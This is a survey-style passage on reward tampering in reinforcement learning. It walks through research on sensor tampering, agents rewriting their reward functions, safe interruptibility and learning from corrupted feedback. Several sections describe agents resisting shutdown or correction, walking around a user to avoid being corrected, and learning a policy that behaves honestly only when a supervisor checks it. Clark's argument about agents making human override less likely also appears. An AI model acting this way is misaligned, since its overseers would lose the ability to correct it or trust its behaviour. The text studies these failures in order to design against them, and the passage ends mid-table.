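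Everitt and colleagues argue that if reward depends on an agent's beliefs, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also represent progress on the task. Training a model only to predict observations gives it no incentive to represent facts that never affect them. The grid meets the second condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can always remove the pictures. To predict what it would see after removing them, its model has to keep track of the real diamonds. If nothing ever revealed the real diamonds, no reward based on the agent's beliefs could reflect whether it had collected any.

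The reward also depends on how the model represents its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the room is at 20 degrees, and the only other possibility it considers is 17. Its model stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. If further training swaps the two positions, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although the room hasn't changed. The agent would then get more reward by cooling the room to 17 degrees.

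Whether the agent interferes with such changes depends on how it plans. An agent that foresees how a changed model would affect its later choices may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model, and so may resist useful training. It could also achieve its aim by making sure that any change to the model comes with a matching change to the reward function. The alternative is an agent that plans as if its present model would guide all its future actions. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model, under two conditions:

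- The reward function is fixed.
- The model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The second condition would fail if engineers inspected the agent's beliefs and gave it more resources when they liked what they found. The agent could then benefit from changing its model to impress them. The design also requires the agent to assume that its later selves won't treat changes in the model as information about the world.

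A reward over beliefs does not stop an agent from changing the parts of the world that its goal refers to, which may include people. In 2001 Hibbard proposed rewarding AI systems for human expressions of happiness. He later recognised that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. His remedy is to judge future situations by the values people held earlier, as represented in the agent's model, so that the agent can't raise its score by changing people's values.

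### Goals that include the sensor

It might seem that any goal over environment states would prevent input tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample. In their model, a state s includes the condition of the agent's reward sensor, and d is the function by which that sensor turns the correct reward into the reported one. They define the utility function

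u(s) = d(u′(s))

where u′(s) is the correct reward. This is a function of the environment's state, but it scores what the sensor would report in that state. An agent that maximises it will jam the sensor at the highest value, just as a reward-seeking agent would. For the heating agent, the goal "the world is such that my sensor reads 20" is formally a goal about the world, but the lamp satisfies it.

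Everitt and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to depend only on the *inner state*, which is everything except the condition of the sensor. Two states that differ only in the sensor must then have the same utility, so the agent gains nothing directly by changing the sensor. If the utilities differ by at most ε, the direct gain is also at most ε. Hibbard told them that his utility functions were different in spirit from these, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

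The condition may be hard to check, because a designer has to know which parts of the agent's model represent the sensor, and these may be impossible to identify in a neural network. It is also hard to write a utility function for a vague aim such as making people happy. Reward signals avoid both difficulties because the designer only has to judge the results.

### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter try to keep the convenience of rewards without making reward the goal. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function. It starts with a list of candidate functions, each with a probability, and drops those that conflict with the rewards it observes.

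This change is not enough, because the agent can falsify the evidence. Suppose a chess agent is considering two positions, one neutral and one lost. Both candidate utility functions give the neutral position 0. The correct function, which has probability 2/3, gives the lost position −1, and the incorrect one, which has probability 1/3, gives it 1. If the agent loses deliberately and jams its sensor at 1, only the incorrect function fits the evidence, so the agent values the loss at 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint, a value-learning agent of this kind gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward-seeker would.

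The constraint compares two predictions. The agent's model of the world gives a probability B(r | s) of *observing* reward r in state s, which takes account of any jammed sensor. Its candidate utility functions give a probability C(r | s) that r is the *correct* reward for that state. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In the chess example, the model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty once the sensor is jammed, but the candidates give it a probability of only 1/3. The constraint therefore forbids the action.

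| Action | Value without the constraint | Does the constraint allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | yes |
| Lose, sensor intact | (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3 | yes |
| Lose, sensor jammed at 1 | 1 | no |

The constrained agent chooses the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter's main theorem is that the value of any permitted action equals its expected utility under the agent's current probabilities for the candidates. The agent therefore can't raise this value by planning to receive convenient evidence, though it can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking would break the first rule.

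The method's main advantage is that designers can query the agent's two sets of probabilities instead of listing the actions that count as tampering. Some harmless tampering gets through. In the neutral position, a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test because the correct reward is 0 under both candidates. But the agent has no incentive to jam the sensor, and Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors rarely get jammed by accident.

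They tried the method in a small simulation with five inner states and four sensor conditions: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3, the maximum. The constrained agent could usually choose only states with an intact sensor. Its designers could work out the right probabilities for its ten candidate utility functions from two well-chosen states in which they knew the sensor was intact. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the agent could choose any state directly and did not have to learn how the world worked.

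The assumptions are demanding, since the two sets of probabilities must agree exactly whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter leave open what happens if the agreement is only approximate. The problem can also return if the list of candidates includes the function from their counterexample, which scores whatever the sensor reports, because no observed reward can ever count against that function. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the function may do little harm if its initial probability is small enough.

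Everitt and Hutter's proof also covers only one action followed by one reward, and they list the extension to repeated actions as an open problem. An agent that acts repeatedly might remove the constraint from its own software. Hibbard warns that any agent that maximises utility under constraints has an incentive to do this.

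## When will an agent change its reward function?

The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and a capable agent may be able to rewrite it. *Reward-function tampering* covers this, as well as interference with the feedback that designers use to train or update the function. It doesn't cover an agent taping a picture over its camera, which leaves the reward function unchanged. For example, a robot that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might tamper with its reward function by writing its own update that gives every situation the highest score. Everitt and colleagues also mention a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent could use such a bug to set its own score.

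Engineers can isolate or encrypt the reward program, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They look instead for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper. Basing reward on the agent's whole history can in principle prevent input tampering, but it does not prevent the agent from changing its reward function, because the original function can't penalise the agent once another function has replaced it.

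### A grid that contains its own reward settings

Everitt and colleagues model the problem with another version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. At each step,

observed reward = diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area + rock parameter × rocks in the goal area

The designers want the agent to gather diamonds, so the intended reward parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the grid initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent steps on the *user tile*, the user corrects both parameters. Each parameter also has its own tile, which flips it between −1 and +1 when the agent steps there. The agent starts next to the user tile, and the direct way to the rocks and diamonds crosses it, but the agent can walk around it.

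The *implemented* reward function is the one in force at a given step, and the *intended* reward function is the one the designers want. The designers expect the two to match eventually if the agent doesn't walk around the user or visit a parameter tile. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition like this. Walking around the user to avoid a correction therefore counts as tampering, as does rewriting the function at a parameter tile. The definition depends on how people interpret the grid. In an ordinary game with the same moves and rewards, the parameter tiles would just be switches, and using them would be good play.

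A standard reinforcement learner maximises the observed reward. It sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, its observed reward is 2 per step, although the intended reward is 0. In the influence diagram, the reason to tamper is the path

first action → next reward function → next reward

The designers would like the agent to earn its reward through the state of the grid instead:

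first action → next state → next reward

The standard agent chooses between these paths solely by how much reward each brings. It would have a reason to tamper except in special cases, such as when the implemented reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

### Scoring the future by the present function

In one remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the Gödel machine, the agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. Write R(s; f) for the reward that function f gives to state s. At the first step, a standard agent tries to maximise

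R(s₂; f₂) + R(s₃; f₃) + …

where f₂ and f₃ are the functions that will be in force at those steps. An agent that uses *current-reward-function optimisation* tries to maximise

R(s₂; f₁) + R(s₃; f₁) + …

This agent gains nothing from setting both parameters to +1, because its present function gives −1 for each diamond whatever the tiles say later.

The agent's current reward function can still change, and the agent then pursues something else. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this *time inconsistency*, and they distinguish agents that plan for it from agents that don't.

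The *foreseeing* agent ("TI-considering") takes into account that a different reward function may guide its later actions. It works backwards from the last step, finds what its later self would do in each state under each reward function, and scores the results by its present function. It corresponds to the realistic agent, which judges a rewrite by its present goal and correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. The *ignoring* agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions.

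For example, suppose an agent that walks over the user tile has time to keep one object in the goal area for 12 steps. Walking around the tile takes two extra moves, which leaves 10 steps. The agent's current reward function rewards rocks, but if it meets the user on the tile, it will bring a diamond instead.

| Route | Total the foreseeing agent expects | Total the ignoring agent expects |
|---|---|---|
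| Over the user tile | −12 | 12 |
| Around the user tile | 10 | 10 |

The foreseeing agent walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. The ignoring agent takes the shorter route through the user tile, where the user corrects its reward function. It then plans with the corrected function, so it gathers diamonds as intended. It crosses the user tile only because that route is shorter, so if the tile were out of the way, it would gather rocks too.

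The diagram for the foreseeing agent contains the path

first action → next reward function → second action → later state → later reward

so the agent can benefit from controlling what its later self wants. Everitt and colleagues argue that, under three assumptions, its only instrumental goal for the reward function is to preserve it. For the ignoring agent, the imagined second action depends on the present function, so no path leads from the next function to a reward. It has no instrumental goal to change the function or to keep it the same.

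### Three assumptions about the reward function

The foreseeing agent needs all three assumptions, while the ignoring agent needs only the first and third. Each assumption is easy to overlook and can fail in ordinary circumstances.

- **The reward function is private**, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other agents can read the function, because an agent may then adopt a new one to convince them that it will cooperate. In the grid, it would fail if a gate to the goal area opened only while the diamond parameter was at +1. Even the ignoring agent would then have a reason to step on that tile, whatever it wanted to collect.
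- **The reward function is uninformative**, so changes to it don't help the agent predict what will happen in the world. Suppose the user bothers to correct the parameters only when there are diamonds left to find. A foreseeing agent might flip a parameter just to see whether the user flips it back. The ignoring agent has no such reason, because it plans as if it would never see the later functions.
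- **The reward function scores only states of the world**, and not the reward function that will be in force. Designers could break this assumption by trying to make an agent welcome updates. If they added a bonus for every update it installed, the agent would have a reason to bring about updates regardless of their content.

Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions will often hold only partly. The diagrams then guarantee nothing, but they still show designers which connections to look for.

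### Agents that ignore interruptions

The ignoring agent is based on earlier work about off switches. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains why a learner might interfere with one. If shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent that expects a positive return has a reason to prevent it, and an agent that expects a negative return has a reason to cause it.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, and carrying them in is more important. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in. The robot may learn from this to stay inside, even though the designers' view of the task hasn't changed.

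In one numerical example, an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step on a route that repeatedly passes through a place where an operator may stop it. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the uninterrupted route is worth 2, so interruptions make staying the better choice only if they reduce the route's value below 1.8. If the operator stops the agent at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account stays where it is.

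Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate *interruption policy*, under which it might stop or step back from a cliff. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions.

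Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Suppose an action brings no immediate reward, and afterwards the robot can carry on, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0. The operator makes it stop half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning always uses the better of the two options and values the action at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses whichever option the robot actually takes next, so its estimate averages 4.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They fix this by having Sarsa use the option its own policy would have picked. They also prove a weaker version of the property, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that learns any deterministic computable environment.

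These proofs describe what happens in the limit, and the guarantee for Q-learning and Sarsa assumes that the agent can always reach any state from any other. The proofs also require a button that sometimes fails. If the operator always stopped the agent in the same place, the agent could never learn what lies beyond it, so the chance that the button works has to start below 1 and rise slowly. With the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use for their idealised agent, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. They leave open whether the button could become reliable faster.

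### Accepting corrections or avoiding accidents

The indifference that lets a user correct an agent also leaves the agent unprotected against accidents. A foreseeing agent won't step on a parameter tile by mistake if the flip would spoil its plans, but it won't let the user correct it either. An ignoring agent accepts the user's correction, but it would also accept a flip caused by a faulty switch. Everitt and colleagues conclude that which agent is better depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

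*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found the same trade-off in four learning algorithms. In one of two small grids, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky, which made many of its later moves random, as in Miles's grid. Q-learning and the repaired version of Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. So did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that earn more reward.

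Q-learning treats a supervisor's interruption and a drunken stumble as the same kind of event, because in both cases the agent's policy picks one action and its body carries out another. Designers can get the right behaviour in both grids only by treating the two events differently. If they record the move the drunk agent *tried* to make, and treat where it ended up as a fact about the world, the agent will learn to avoid whisky. But they must know in advance which changes of action are accidents, and the method doesn't work if the change depends on how the agent would behave in other situations.

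Langlois and Everitt also tested what happens when a supervisor checks an agent's policy in a simulation. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

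| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and repaired Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | exploits | would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | works honestly | exploits | 3 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. The evolution strategy received the most reward because it found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the algorithms with the lowest reward may be the most desirable here, since their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Ordinary Sarsa avoids the situation where the supervisor would stop it but doesn't learn to fool the supervisor. An algorithm can therefore account for future interruptions without learning to deceive.

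The algorithms' behaviour in this test depends on the equation each one solves. The difference had seemed to lie in whether an algorithm is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, but ordinary Sarsa, repaired Sarsa and the evolution strategy are all on-policy and each behaved differently. Two of these algorithms kept getting −3 when 3 was available, which also counts against the assumption that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward.

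### A test with deep learning

These experiments used small worlds and mostly simple algorithms. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built current-reward-function optimisation into deep reinforcement learning. One of their tests uses a modified version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Diamonds earn 1 per step and rocks −1, but the agent can flip a switch that makes each rock appear to earn 10.

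The agent first trains in a grid without the switch, where it learns a model of the reward. In the full grid, whenever a reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself and trains both for 5,000 updates, one with the new experience and one without. It then simulates both copies and scores them with its *current* reward model and value estimates. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. A copy that learns from the inflated reward starts pushing rocks, which the current model scores badly, so the agent discards the experience.

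The agent needs to look this far ahead. When Opryshko and colleagues instead compared the policy before and after a single update, the check was unreliable because the reward model and value estimates already favoured the new behaviour by the time the policy changed.

The method was tested in four grids and on three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Its results were close to those of an agent trained directly on the intended reward, while the ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The paper proves that if the agent's scores are accurate to within ε, it will reject any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε. With a discount factor of 0.95 and simulations of 30 steps, errors of up to 0.05 in the reward model and 1 in the value estimates give an ε of about 1, so the guarantee covers only experiences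 that would lower the intended return by more than about 2.

A simpler method did equally well in five of the seven tasks, including the changed grid. It freezes the reward model after the first stage of training and then trains the agent on the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. It failed badly in a grid where the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell and crossing it is penalized only if a supervisor is present. The reward model had errors in this task, and nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run of an agent trained on the intended reward. So the check is useful mainly where the early data don't fully capture the task.

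The changed grid also leaves out the hardest part of the original problem, which is that the agent starts with the wrong reward function. In the changed grid, the agent starts with the right one and only has to protect it. If an agent in the original grid used the same check, it would tend to reject the user's correction, because a copy that learned from the correction would gather fewer rocks. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor starting model can entrench bad preferences, and that the check can't catch an error the model has already learned.

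Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the worry about agents resisting correction to human override in general. If an agent regards its goal as settled and expects its overseers' interventions to correct neither the goal nor its own mistakes, the chance that they will intervene lowers its expected success. A correctly specified goal of human welfare gives the agent a reason not to kill anyone, but it may still have a reason to make an override less likely, since it can do that without hurting people. The argument is theoretical, although Clark also reports a pre-registered test of whether current AI systems can work it out from its premises. Clark notes that researchers disagree about how common such settled goals are. The argument fits the foreseeing agent well, but not an agent that is unsure of its goal and expects to learn from being corrected.

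### Learning the intended reward

An agent that is unsure of its goal needs a way to evaluate plans that will change what it believes the goal to be. If it scores each plan by the reward function it will have learned by the end, it can choose a plan that yields less of everything it might value. Suppose plan A collects 5 diamonds and 9 rocks, and leads past a user who says that only diamonds count. Plan B collects 4 diamonds and 8 rocks, and leads past a user who says that only rocks count. The agent expects a score of 5 from A and 8 from B, so it picks B, although A yields more of both.

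*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it can make choices that are worse according to every reward function under consideration. These agents may also refuse to learn, or manipulate the learning process. The paper defines two properties that a learning process should have. It is *unriggable* if the agent cannot steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment.

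Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse holds only if the agent considers enough possible environments. Suppose a fair coin in a box determines whether the agent will learn to value rocks or diamonds, and the agent can turn the coin over without looking. The agent can't favour either outcome, because the chances stay at one half. But turning the coin over still changes which reward function the agent ends up with, so the process is influenceable. If the agent also considered an environment in which the coin certainly shows heads, it could rig the result there by turning the coin over.

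Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward itself and treats everything the user does as evidence about it. Suppose the agent in the grid believes that the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds and gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If the user says "diamonds", the agent becomes 95 per cent sure of diamonds. If the agent flips a parameter itself, its belief stays at 50 per cent, because the flip is equally likely whatever the user wants. The agent therefore has no reason to visit the parameter tiles and goes to the user as soon as possible.

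The agent must take account of what it will learn later. Suppose 10 steps remain, the user is out of the way, and asking takes 2 steps. Having the right object in the goal area earns an intended reward of 1 per step, and having the wrong one earns −1. The agent expects a total of 0 if it guesses and 8 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 7.2 if it asks first. Everitt and colleagues warn that programming the agent to score all its plans by its current best guess turns it into an ignoring agent, which would see no benefit in asking.

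The three assumptions have counterparts for the user's answers. The answers must not directly affect the world, give the agent any information about how the world will develop, or be what the agent is rewarded for. Under these assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the answers is to make them more informative about the intended reward.

Direct learning depends heavily on the *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each possible goal. The designer has to write this function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the function from experience. If the designer mistakenly assumes that every parameter change reflects the user's wishes, an agent that steps on a parameter tile may become 95 per cent sure of the wrong goal. If the designer treats a real correction as noise, the agent ignores it. One proposal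 is to assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want. But this assumption is unreliable in the most important case, when the agent has tampered with the user's message, because such a message need not look like the work of a rational user.

### What would the user have said?

The other design doesn't need a hand-written likelihood function. The designers choose a *safe policy*, which is simple and has little influence on the user. The agent works out which reward function it would have been given if it had followed that policy from the start, and evaluates its plans by that *counterfactual reward function*. The agent gains nothing by tampering with the actual function, because its current actions can't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

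In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the parameters can predict that following this policy would have led to a reward function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The result depends on the choice of safe policy. If the safe policy were to stand still at the start, the user would never have corrected the parameters, and the agent would gather rocks.

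The agents differ more clearly if we move the user tile two steps away from the direct route. In the table, we assume there is enough time for a detour and that the counterfactual agent knows how the user makes updates.

| Agent | User tile on the direct route | User tile out of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | the same |
| Foreseeing | walks around the user and gathers rocks | gathers rocks |
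| Ignoring | passes the user and gathers diamonds | gathers rocks |
| Direct learner | asks the user and gathers diamonds | makes a detour to ask, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | gathers diamonds | gathers diamonds without asking |

The counterfactual agent can ignore corrections it should accept. Suppose the user sees the agent crush a flower bed while pushing a diamond, and changes the reward function to protect flowers. The safe policy would not have harmed the flowers, so under it the user might never have made the change, and the agent may disregard it. The method also assumes that the user would respond to the safe policy by the same rules the agent has observed in practice.

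### The price of wanting to know

Both kinds of learner can plan for several possible goals at once, which may make them more careful about side effects than the ignoring agent. They also need more computation. If the user can give either of two answers at each of ten points, the direct learner must consider 1,024 sequences of answers for a single plan, and each leads to different beliefs about the goal. The counterfactual agent must predict two histories for every plan, the real one and the one under the safe policy. The ignoring agent needs only its present reward function and a prediction of what its actions will do.

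The learners also have a reason to get information out of the user. In the earlier example, asking was worth 7.2 to the direct learner. An agent that cared only about rocks and diamonds would gain from forcing an answer even if the user didn't want to give one, a problem Everitt and colleagues illustrate with forceful interrogation. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from choosing which goal it learns, but the agent can still use unacceptable means to learn faster.

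Everitt and colleagues therefore propose combining the designs. The agent would learn the intended reward and plan for what it might learn, but ignore the possibility that someone might replace its learning process. If the learning began to cause trouble, the user could install a process that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist. It would also have no reason to protect its learning process from accidental damage.

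## How can an agent learn from corrupted feedback?

An agent with no reason to tamper can still receive false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, after which the sensor reports the maximum reward. It also describes a real agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, which earned a high score but lost every race. Both agents observe only the reward they receive, so learning the intended task requires a further assumption or another source of information.

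### Two worlds with the same rewards

Everitt and colleagues start from a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward between 0 and 1 in each. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* adds a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state:

observed reward in state s = C(s, intended reward in s)

The corruption function C turns every reward in the shower into 1 and leaves rewards unchanged where there is no corruption. *Regret* measures an agent's failure as how much less intended reward it collects than an agent that knew the correct rewards from the start. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any of the worlds it might be in.

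An agent cannot learn the task if there are no limits on how its feedback can be corrupted. For example, a robot that observes a reward of 0.8 when it stands in the kitchen and 1 when it stands in the shower cannot tell which place has the higher true reward, because either observation could be corrupted.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| Intended reward if the shower is corrupt | 0.8 | 0 |
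| Intended reward if the kitchen is corrupt | 0.2 | 1 |

The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it always stands in the shower, it loses 0.8 per step in the world where the shower is corrupt. If it always stands in the kitchen, it loses 0.8 per step in the other world. The best it can do is divide its time equally, which loses 0.4 per step in either.

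The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this example. Every world has a counterpart in which each intended reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. An agent that does well in one does badly in the other, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Designers therefore have to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that errors are rare, with at most q corrupt states. The designers may also know that certain states, such as the laboratory, are safe. They can't safely assume that errors are small, because the errors in the shower and the lagoon are huge.

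Even under this assumption, an agent can do badly whether it maximises observed reward or treats it as evidence about the intended reward, as in value reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues prove this even for easy worlds, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where many states have high rewards. In the worst case, both kinds of agent lose 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with 100 such states the loss is 0.99. If the agent that reasons from evidence can't tell which states are corrupt, it ends up preferring some particular value of the observed reward, and a corrupt state may have exactly that value.

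### Choosing at random among good states

Both agents fail because they settle on the state that looks best. *Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids this. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one of them is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. If δ is 0.9, at least 100 states are on the list. The agent picks the corrupt one with a probability of at most 1 per cent and otherwise gets at least 0.9, so it can expect at least 0.891 per step. Raising δ to 0.99 makes each good state better but may leave only 10 on the list, and the guarantee is again 0.891. For n states, the general guarantee is

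expected intended reward per step ≥ δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which guarantees (1 − √(q/n))². In the example, the threshold is 0.968 and the guarantee is 0.938, so the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. If 4 per cent of the states were corrupt, the guarantee would fall to 0.64.

Choosing a state at random helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. Ordinary learners don't get the same protection from their random moves, because they randomise over actions instead of states. If 99 out of 100 actions lead to the shower, a random action almost always ends there, but a quantiliser choosing at random between the shower and the kitchen picks each half the time.

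A quantiliser gives up little of its observed score when intended behaviour scores nearly as well as cheating. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so it could give up about 20 per cent of its observed score and choose among many ways of winning. If tampering scores far higher than intended behaviour, the threshold has to be much lower. An agent that can't stay in one good state has to estimate the value of every policy before choosing among them. Everitt and colleagues call that version of the method unsuitable for practical use.

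They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. Goal tiles have an intended reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1, and one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has an intended reward of 0. The table gives the average intended reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those that look better.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
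|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got an observed reward of about 0.92 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilisers usually earned much more true reward, although their results varied widely between runs. With a single goal tile, the quantiliser with the highest threshold earned a true reward of only 0.05, whereas choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile would have averaged 0.45. The guarantee doesn't cover these grids, because most of their tiles are worth only 0.1.

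### Asking about one room from another

An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if its sensor doesn't work in the shower, it gets no reliable report of the shower's reward. Feedback is *decoupled* if the agent can also receive reports about states it is not in. For example, suppose a robot can ask about all three rooms from any room, and the answers are corrupted in at most one room. If it asks from every room, at least two of its three answers about each room are correct, so it can rely on the majority answer.

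| Robot's location | Reported reward for kitchen | Reported reward for hall | Reported reward for shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary learner would see only each room's report about itself (0.8, 0.5 and 1) and would head for the shower. The decoupled robot can take a majority vote in each column, which gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0. If only two rooms could report on the shower, the vote might be tied. In general, the agent needs either one report from a state known to be safe or reports from more than 2q states, since at most q of those can be wrong and all the correct ones agree.

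Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the intended rewards in a finite expected time if every state meets one of these two conditions and the agent can get from any state to any other. In that case, the regret per step of the agent that treats rewards as evidence shrinks to zero.

The theorem helps to compare sources of feedback. Stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a person in a safe laboratory can evaluate situations that arise elsewhere, so both sources can meet the theorem's conditions. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, by contrast, an agent infers what a person wants by watching the person act, which mostly reveals the value of states that are easy to reach from the present one. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where the agent misperceives the person's actions in one state and gets no contrary evidence from other states. The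 agent concludes that the person likes that state, so it stays there.

The vote corrects only errors that depend on where the agent is. If the evaluator wrongly thinks that robots belong in the shower, the feedback from every room contains the same mistake. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and the corruption function never changes. An agent with a delusion box could violate both assumptions.

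### A reward stored in two blocks

Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a separate channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. An agent can exploit a badly chosen reward, like the boat's score, but it can't interfere with the delivery. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection by passing all feedback through physical objects that the agent can move in a three-dimensional simulated world.

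The main device is a pair of blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them as its reward. At each step, a feedback program sets this distance by positioning the *offset* block. If the agent pushes the offset block, the next reward is wrong, but the program then puts the block back. The program never moves the *base* block, so if the agent moves it, all later rewards are wrong.

The simulator keeps the intended score separately, where the agent cannot see it. Researchers can therefore measure how well the agent did the task and how much the number it read differed from the number the program wrote. This difference doesn't show whether the agent tried to tamper, since it may have bumped into a block by accident. Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

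In one task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An ordinary reinforcement learner ignored the apples and carried away the blocks that transmitted its reward, because moving them changed the reward far more than any apple did. An agent that learned to imitate a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone, even though it also received the demonstrator's actions through blocks.

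### Rating an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in this world. It replaces rewards with *approval*, an overseer's rating of an action's long-term merits. The agent tries to get the best rating at each step and ignores later ratings, so it has no reason to go looking for the blocks. But if it is already next to one, picking it up may still raise the rating it gets for that action.

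*Decoupled approval* separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. It then uses the rating to change the probability of the action it asked about.

For example, suppose the overseer gives work a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently works half the time and tampers half the time.

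| | Average rating received for work | Average rating received for tampering |
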